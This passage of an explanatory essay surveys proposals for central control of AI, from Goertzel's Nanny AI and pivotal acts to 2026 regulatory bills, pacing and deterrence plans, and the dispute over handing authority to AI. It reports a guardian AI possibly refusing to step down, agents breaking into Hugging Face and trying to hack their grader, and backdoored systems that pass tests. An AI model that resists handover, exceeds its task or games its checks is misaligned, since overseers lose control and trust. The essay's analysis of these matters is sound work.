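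- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

He described its intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is a large gap, since apes have no say in whether people cut down their forests. Turchin and colleagues class such a Nanny as a form of superintelligence. It is limited only in comparison with what might come later.

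Three of Goertzel's five premises match the early steps of the argument for control. The other two are more distinctive. He thought a Nanny should come first because it would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity, and that it should be temporary because a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel did not like his own proposal. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies but believed armed gangs would take over if governments disappeared. *Nanny AI*, an entry in an AI safety wiki, summarises his view by saying that the Nanny may be a "necessary evil", though his own phrase was "a practical necessity". He described his article as a "call to brains" to get people thinking about the Nanny and its alternatives.

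Someone would have to install such an AI. Goertzel thought that either one party could do it without anyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments could do it by cooperating much more closely. One worry is that the developers might secretly program the AI to obey only them. Goertzel replied that others would probably capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international project would reduce the risk. Researchers still take this danger seriously. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems that pass security tests but are secretly loyal to them.

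Goertzel's emphasis shifted within a year or so. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) denied that the only choices were to restrict AI development or to proceed recklessly. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a network meant to prevent any single owner from controlling AI, and he has since become a prominent supporter of decentralised AI.

### Is a limited guardian any easier to make safe?

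The Nanny's list of goals shows why Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it would raise most of the safety problems of a superintelligence. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of its plans. To prevent dangerous technologies, it has to tell them apart from harmless ones. It also has to accept correction despite a strong inhibition against changing its goals. When Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's article on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov commented that a Nanny seemed even harder to build than a friendly superintelligence, because the usual difficulties remain and the designers also want it to do one specific job.

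Goertzel found this wholly implausible. A superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through every change, and no one knew how to ensure that. The Nanny would change little after it was built, so building it would be "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

He was right that a fixed system avoids one hard problem, but his confidence about the rest depended on what kind of AI people would build. He expected advanced AI to come from designs in which programmers write the goals down explicitly, and he conceded that making a Nanny might be harder if its designers had a weak understanding of how it worked. Today's leading models don't have explicitly written goals, and their developers have only a weak understanding of how they work. Those developers can't write in a rule against changing goals and be sure it will hold.

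Goertzel also had to answer Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replied that this applied to an AI competing with others of similar power, and the Nanny would have no rivals. But Omohundro's argument applies even without rivals, because an AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

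One response is to make the guardian less intelligent. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of Nanny, from Goertzel's version down to a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving AI. In between are a network of narrow "AI police" and a system that relies more on a huge store of knowledge than on general reasoning. They hope for an AI strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. Nobody has shown that such a level exists. The capability required may also rise, because the guardian must keep up with researchers as they get better AI to help them.

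Turchin has also proposed making the guardian from a copy of a human mind running on a computer, if that ever becomes possible. *First human upload as AI Nanny* presents this as safer than Goertzel's design because the system would be more like a person. Such a system might well be easier to understand, but Goertzel wanted a machine partly because he thought power corrupts people, and a copied human would presumably have the same weakness.

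### Would a temporary guardian step down?

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children grow up. But his Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, so people would be under AI rule before and after the handover unless they changed the plan.

A machine that reliably followed its goals might be more likely to leave than a human ruler, since it would have no pride or family fortune to protect. But leaving is only one of its seven goals. If the designers fail to make it follow them, it may not leave by the deadline or meet the other goals, and by then it would control the robots and the surveillance.

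Even a Nanny that follows its instructions could have a reason to stay in charge. It is supposed to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and the most threatening is the more intelligent AI meant to replace it. If people disagree with the Nanny about when that successor is safe enough to build, its instruction to listen to them doesn't require it to defer. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misunderstand even that instruction.

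Goertzel also called the 200-year limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggested that if people hadn't solved the hard problems by then, they might launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally". Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the objection that people could not undo the mistake if they discovered a fatal flaw shortly after switching the Nanny on.

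Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that new arrangements for global governance be explicitly temporary, to keep options open. With human institutions, an expiry date works because courts, voters, rival states or soldiers can refuse to obey an authority that stays past its term. A singleton can prevent every threat to its supremacy, and Bostrom thought that one with good enough surveillance and security technology might last for ever. Such an authority would step down on time only if it chose to, unless people kept some means of stopping it. But if people could stop it, perhaps the groups it was supposed to control could too.

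### When states can no longer protect anyone

Goertzel thought of the Nanny as a kind of government. Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, argued that it might have to replace the governments we have. In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Torres borrowed the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for a world in which a few people can kill a great many. Torres gave an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined three people sending trucks full of tiny armed drones into New York. If they sent ten million drones and one in ten found a target, they would kill a million people.

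The argument next draws on Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who held that people give up some freedom to a state in return for protection. If anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, the state can't provide that protection. Torres describes the case of a man in California who blackmailed women and girls with recordings from their own computers. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. He might have escaped punishment if he had worked from a country with neither the will nor the means to prosecute him.

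In a 2018 book chapter, Torres objected to the obvious remedy, more surveillance, because the technologies that empower criminals also weaken the state's ability to enforce the law, including any law the surveillance would require. Torres saw only one plausible solution, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, with which people would make a new social contract. The Nautilus essay compares it to a philosopher king, who could hold everyone's data without people constantly worrying about misuse.

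The claim that weakened states can't recover by increasing surveillance is the least convincing part of this argument. Surveillance technology has improved too, and the FBI did catch the blackmailer. His case suggests that enforcement often fails at borders, where better cooperation between police forces would help. It is also hard to see who would build the supersingleton and protect it from attack during construction if states had become too weak to enforce their laws. Its builders would have to start well before the collapse that is supposed to justify it.

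Torres's case rests on ruling out the other options, so it fails if any of them is good enough. Torres called the philosopher king "a fantastical proposal" and acknowledged that defensive technologies might stay ahead of offensive ones. Torres concluded in the chapter that researchers should prioritise making superintelligence safe, since everything else depended on it. Torres later became one of the best-known critics of the movement to build such machines. In a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argued against trying to build AGI at all and in favour of AI for well-defined tasks.

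### One decisive act

A guardian that rules for 200 years could go wrong at any point in that time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, considered a much shorter use of AI, the "pivotal act". This is a single action big enough to move humanity off a dangerous course, which in practice usually means preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

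In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They reason that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group succeeds but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down, for instance by sending tiny machines to destroy their chips.

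Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, in a June 2022 essay, was burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. He used it to show roughly how much power such an act would need and did not recommend it as a plan. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else, and one strong enough to do so would already need to be very well aligned. Muehlhauser and Salamon found much the same difficulty with the Nanny.

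A single pivotal act may not be enough either. Companies could rebuild the chip factories within several years, so someone would have to prevent that or use the time well. Unless governments took over the job, the AI would have to keep watching for new factories, and it would become something like a Nanny.

Turchin and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, planned in the 2000s to create the first friendly AI itself, but later switched to safety research for others to use. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for governments to ban large training runs worldwide and to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban. He still wanted to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, but he no longer expected a safe AI to stop them.

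### Does such a plan start the race it fears?

Critch accepts the first two steps of the argument for a pivotal act but objects to a private company planning one, because the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff who see the rest of the world as an enemy find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and in a growing company they begin to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Staff also change jobs, so competitors will learn of the plan and fear for their property, and perhaps their lives.

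Suppose a company can finish its AI in 12 months with full safety tests, or in nine without them. It may well do the tests if coming second only means losing some customers, but it has a strong reason to skip them if a rival that finishes first will use its AI to destroy the company's data centres. The rival's plan, which was supposed to prevent an unsafe AI, has then made one more likely.

This could be worse between countries. If an American AI shut down Chinese laboratories, that might be an act of war, as Turchin and colleagues point out, and a government that expected it might strike first. They compare such an AI to nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine", a bomb able to kill everyone, which could be so provocative that just building it would invite attack.

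Critch does think humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it. He suggests that the companies show neutral, influential outsiders what their systems can do, so that others help regulate the technology. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions take smaller steps towards the same result, which takes more coordination but involves less extreme risks.

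Defenders of pivotal acts mostly don't dispute these harms. One commenter on Critch's post said the disagreement was about whether institutions such as the United Nations will listen, and noted that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. If nobody will act in time, a dangerous plan may still look better than none. By 2026 Critch's approach had partly worked. Executives at leading companies were publicly asking governments to restrain the whole industry, but governments had not agreed on an international limit.

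Another commenter asked why a safe AI in the lead would have to attack anyone, when it could help produce vaccines, broker agreements, and shut down other AIs only when they tried to harm people. Turchin and colleagues describe a similar distinction, drawn by the researcher Daniel Dewey, between a "proactive" AI that stops other AIs from appearing and a "reactive" one that only limits the danger they pose. A reactive AI would alarm rivals less, but it would be of little use if a hostile AI could do its damage before anyone responded.

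### Ways to do without a single AI ruler

Torres and the defenders of pivotal acts both rely on the claim that there is no better option. Turchin and colleagues collected proposals for making every AI in the world safe, rather than one particular system, and sorted them by how many advanced AIs would exist under each.

| Approach | How it would prevent disaster | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
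| No AI | A ban, or limits on something scarce such as chip factories | Only a very powerful global authority could enforce it |
| One AI | The first advanced AI prevents or controls the rest | Rivals may go to war to stop it, and its own safety is uncertain |
| Many AIs | AIs watch one another and together contain any that turns dangerous | They might fight, or one might come to dominate |
| Humans merged with AI | People become part of the most capable systems | The technology is far behind, and an AI without human parts might overtake them |

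A machine singleton belongs under "one AI", along with the Nanny, the supersingleton and the pivotal act. The closest alternative is a world of many AIs. Turchin and colleagues compare it to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. As long as the cooperating AIs are together more capable than any rogue AI, they can contain it, and a mistake in one AI's goals doesn't determine the whole outcome. But a rogue AI may not need to be stronger than all the others combined if it can release a deadly virus before they react.

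The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another possibility, many narrow AI services that don't pursue goals of their own. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that people will turn these tools into agents, systems that act on their own, because agents are more efficient. The leading AI companies now sell agents, much as he expected.

Nearly all of these approaches include some form of AI police. Drexler's services could supply the surveillance to catch rogue AIs, and people who had merged with AI would need protection from systems that had dropped the human part. Even under a ban, someone would have to watch for secret projects. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that the world lacked the coordination to build a Nanny, and preferred to start with limited systems that might grow into a police force.

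Their simplest Nanny, the surveillance network that only enforces a ban, avoids many of the technical objections. It doesn't need to understand human values or run an economy, and its makers could limit it to raising an alarm. People would still write the rules and decide how to respond to violations. But a network limited in this way can't replace a human authority that is too slow or divided to act, which was the reason for wanting an AI in charge.

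## Who calls for central control of AI today, and what do they propose?

People who call for central control of AI today mostly want humans to hold that control, and many of them run or work for AI companies. Their proposals range from an industry-funded testing body to a treaty that would ban training runs as large as the one that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### What changed in 2026

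The American government restricted some frontier models before Congress had passed any law for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar abilities. Fortune (2026) wrote that the administration was doing all this with few rules and little transparency.

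In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program grading them.

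The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. This is one executive's forecast, and the period it covers doesn't begin until March 2027. The breach is better evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents during its own work, before it has released anything. A law that covers only the release of models wouldn't apply to this.

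Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, brought the subject to a wider public in September when he left Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he and others at Anthropic did worry about AI killing everyone, and that he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

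### A testing body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis's plan is the mildest of the detailed ones. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

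The body would choose a set of tests, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't tune their models to the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

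Hassabis does not say who could overrule the body. A broker can appeal a FINRA decision to the SEC and then to a federal court, so a body built on that model would presumably allow similar appeals.

The plan would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, because the model involved was internal. It is also weak against open-weight models from abroad. The United States could keep a Chinese model out of American products, but anyone could still download it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

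Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis's competitors Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised the idea. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, thought it was better than direct government control, according to Fortune (2026). Regulated companies often prefer a regulator they pay for, so the executives' praise is not strong evidence that the body would be strict.

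In July the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC, and Hassabis told Axios he hoped one would be operating before the end of the year. On 29 September the White House instead announced a weaker, one-page voluntary accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, and that Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Companies that signed are expected to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

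### A judge who could halt a model

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to stop dangerous AI models, as it proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block a model or have it withdrawn, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

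In October Politico obtained a draft bill, based on the framework, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the pay did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but neither it nor any other agency could halt a model itself.

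The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that these limits leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

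Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected safety advocates' objections that the draft bill was too weak. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail why nothing else would prevent the disaster, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The bill also appeared to stop states from using their own powers to suspend a model. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, held Anthropic to its June statement that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework.

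Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but objected that the evaluators would need no licence and so might compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He also gave the best argument for the high bar, which is that a president who disliked a company could abuse an easy power to shut it down, and Anthropic had lost access to its own best models for nearly three weeks that summer.

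Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length a partial reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law and probably needed another look, and that Anthropic would rewrite the language on state laws. He also pointed out that the draft would let a judge halt a company's internal use of a model, which earlier proposals had not allowed. That power matters after the Hugging Face breach, but the breach itself killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so a judge could have acted under the draft only if someone had shown that much worse harm was imminent.

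In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft, one of several competing proposals. The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Bullock considers its emergency shutdown power much stronger. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

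### Slowing the whole frontier

Testing models one at a time does not control how fast companies build them. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition about "pacing the frontier," which means slowing AI development without stopping it. The petition asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing.

The petition does not call for a slowdown yet, and it leaves open who would eventually decide. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed it. But only a small minority of staff signed. According to an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

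The petition's careful wording let people with different aims sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another said he was not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the petition was too soft. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either the recent break-ins or the end of the human race.

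Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models are good enough to learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

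1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it does what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

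Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, and OpenAI followed. The evaluators were to have desks, badges and company laptops, an idea taken from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The evaluators could report a broken promise, but the essay gives them no power to stop a training run.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could block the training of a model that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. That is a much stronger power than the draft bill offered six weeks earlier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and opposes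 weakening companies' liability for harm.

The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Suppose the wait is 90 days and the new model would let researchers work k times as fast as they can with the old one. Because they carry on at the old speed during the wait, the next model arrives 90 × (1 − 1/k) days later than it would have. The delay is 45 days if the new model would double their speed and 81 days if it would make them ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when AI is speeding up research the most, but it can't delay each new model by more than 90 days.

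Anthropic says it has begun a 14-day version of this wait on its own. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety work. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes, and the promise about evaluators has not been fully kept. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without quite giving them an employee's access, partly to protect trade secrets.

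Others object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and said Amodei's essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. A rule that froze everyone's position would help the leader. The November outline partly answers this objection by giving the decisions to regulators, and Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

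### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

None of these plans gives the United States or China a way to stop the other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect the great powers to restrain one another with threats.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The threat is meant to deter every government from making an all-out attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang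 argue that the great powers are already in this position, and recommend making it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack that everyone can see, MAIM requires a government to act before any attack, on its own judgement that a rival's research has gone too far. It might act too late, because progress inside a laboratory is hard to observe, or bomb a project that was never a threat. Destroying a data centre also does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its project or put it underground, which would make other governments more nervous.

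The strategy relies on non-proliferation for terrorists and other small groups, because threats may not deter them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. Control would be central within each country, with no authority above the great powers. Parts of the plan resemble existing American chip controls.

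### One project for everybody

Some people want to put the most advanced AI work in a single organisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such a project would be hard to hide and would provoke China into sabotage or a faster race of its own. A national project would also answer mainly to the president, so *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concentrates on limits inside the organisation.

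An international project could in principle avoid starting a race. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium whose member states would share the benefits of the most advanced AI. A moratorium on everyone else would make it the only organisation in the world allowed to develop such AI. This is the nearest modern equivalent of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and it has the same weakness, which is that governments have to give up their own projects before they know whether they can trust the shared one.

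MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest a less equal model, Intelsat, the international organisation that began building a global satellite network in 1964. Countries bought shares, and the United States initially held about 61%. An "Intelsat for AGI" might appeal to the United States, which could keep a controlling interest while its allies got a vote and part of the profits. The Chinese government would be harder to persuade, so the project might unite the democracies without ending the race with China.

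### Treaties that would stop everyone

Under the strictest proposals, nobody could build superintelligence for now. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing it for 20 years. Governments would license large training runs and prohibit some kinds of AI, including systems that improve other AIs and systems that can break out of their confinement. An international commission would then set common limits, a tribunal would settle disputes, and a shared laboratory would do research within the limits. Work towards more powerful AI that people could control would begin only after that.

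MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's framework would begin to apply. People could keep using existing models.

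To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and put every group of more than 16 top-end 2022 chips, or the equivalent in other generations, in a monitored site. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need roughly five years to reach the limit, so an unmonitored group of that size could not do much. An unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

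Chip limits alone would not work for long, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or moves towards superintelligence. This is probably its most intrusive provision, because research that someone can do at home is harder to detect than chips that fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. If a member broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, in a serious case, disable or destroy the equipment. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

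A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pursue a similar aim within one country by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Casar renewed his call for the bill on the day Amodei published his November outline.

### How governments, competitors and courts responded

Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September essay within hours, although Musk also sells Anthropic a lot of data centre capacity. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking the companies to immediately set up a joint pacing agreement with outside verification, because legislation might come too late.

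Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing's reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants China to agree to limits while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips. He fears that if the Americans held back and China secretly did not, China could end up dominating the world. The one small step governments have managed is a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, which came out of Xi Jinping's state visit in September and is still being set up.

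Companies that slow down together also risk breaking competition law, because an agreement among rivals to limit what they produce is usually illegal. Amodei wants exemptions for specific kinds of coordination, but The Business Times reported that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let companies pace development together. The leaders' public support for a slowdown does not prove that they agreed to act on it, though someone might argue that it already amounts to an unlawful agreement. Each company can still choose to slow down alone, but a lawyer would hesitate to let them negotiate a schedule together. A legal requirement to slow down would largely avoid this problem, which gives the companies one more reason to ask for regulation.

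Eight states have sued OpenAI in state court. They want a judge to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models share human values. If a judge agreed, the case could slow OpenAI more than anything Congress has passed.

### Human authority, but whose?

These proposals have a common fear but put the decisions in very different hands:

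| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could forbid | How they would detect violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Releasing a frontier model that fails its tests | Tests before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Releasing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators |
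| Amodei's November outline | Regulators | Training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards | Evaluators inside companies |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each great power for itself | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI | Spying and chip tracking |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Its member states | All other development of the most advanced AI | Monitoring of computing power |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Any training run above 10^24 calculations | Chip tracking and inspections |

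The proposals in the table also differ in where a decision could be appealed. A company could appeal an American judge's order to a higher court. The United States and China have no higher authority over them, so under a treaty only they could overrule each other, and under MAIM a government that disagreed with a rival's judgement could only retaliate.

People in the same camp also disagree about whom to trust. Axios reported that Altman wants governments to decide the pace through democratic processes. Sacks prefers an industry body to direct federal control, and Anthropic's draft bill would require even the federal government to persuade a judge. Soares, who would stop the companies altogether, complained that the bill would make it harder for a court to block an AI that threatened everyone.

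None of these documents proposes rule by AI. Amodei wants his waiting period so that people stay involved in AI development, and MIRI's treaty would prevent anyone from building a machine capable of ruling. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest when it suggests that AI systems might help with inspections, because a program could check a data centre without passing its secrets to a rival. That would be a limited form of AI-enforced control, since governments would still decide what to do about a violation. In November Amodei and his competitors argued publicly about handing decisions to AI, but they were arguing over remarks by Anthropic's staff, not these proposals.

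## Could rule by an AI be legitimate?

The public argument between AI companies about handing decisions to AI reached a critical point on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported on opinions inside Anthropic in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

### The dispute of November 2026

Anonymous sources familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills doesn't say how many employees hold this view or how much authority they would hand over. Mills also cited a company slide, several years old, that came out in a lawsuit and summed up the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

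The article then attributes to Amodei and others the argument that once AI is clearly better than people at jobs such as curing illness and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. This is Mills's interpretation, and the remarks she quotes from Amodei are narrower. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. In an essay that year he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. He does not say in these remarks that an AI should make laws, although an AI that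 distributed resources across a whole economy would be doing a good part of a government's work.

Rival executives had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control and voice" was "a terrible sales pitch".

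Amodei replied to the article the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In his full post, which NDTV Profit reprinted, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applied the same argument to AI, so his objection would stand even if an AI governed very well.

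He also accused his critics of confusing government by AI with AI that completes a task, such as writing a program from start to finish. He had mixed views on automating tasks. He wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision, and thought it might make sense to slow some uses that threaten jobs. He said other companies sold much the same products as Anthropic while repeating slogans about human control.

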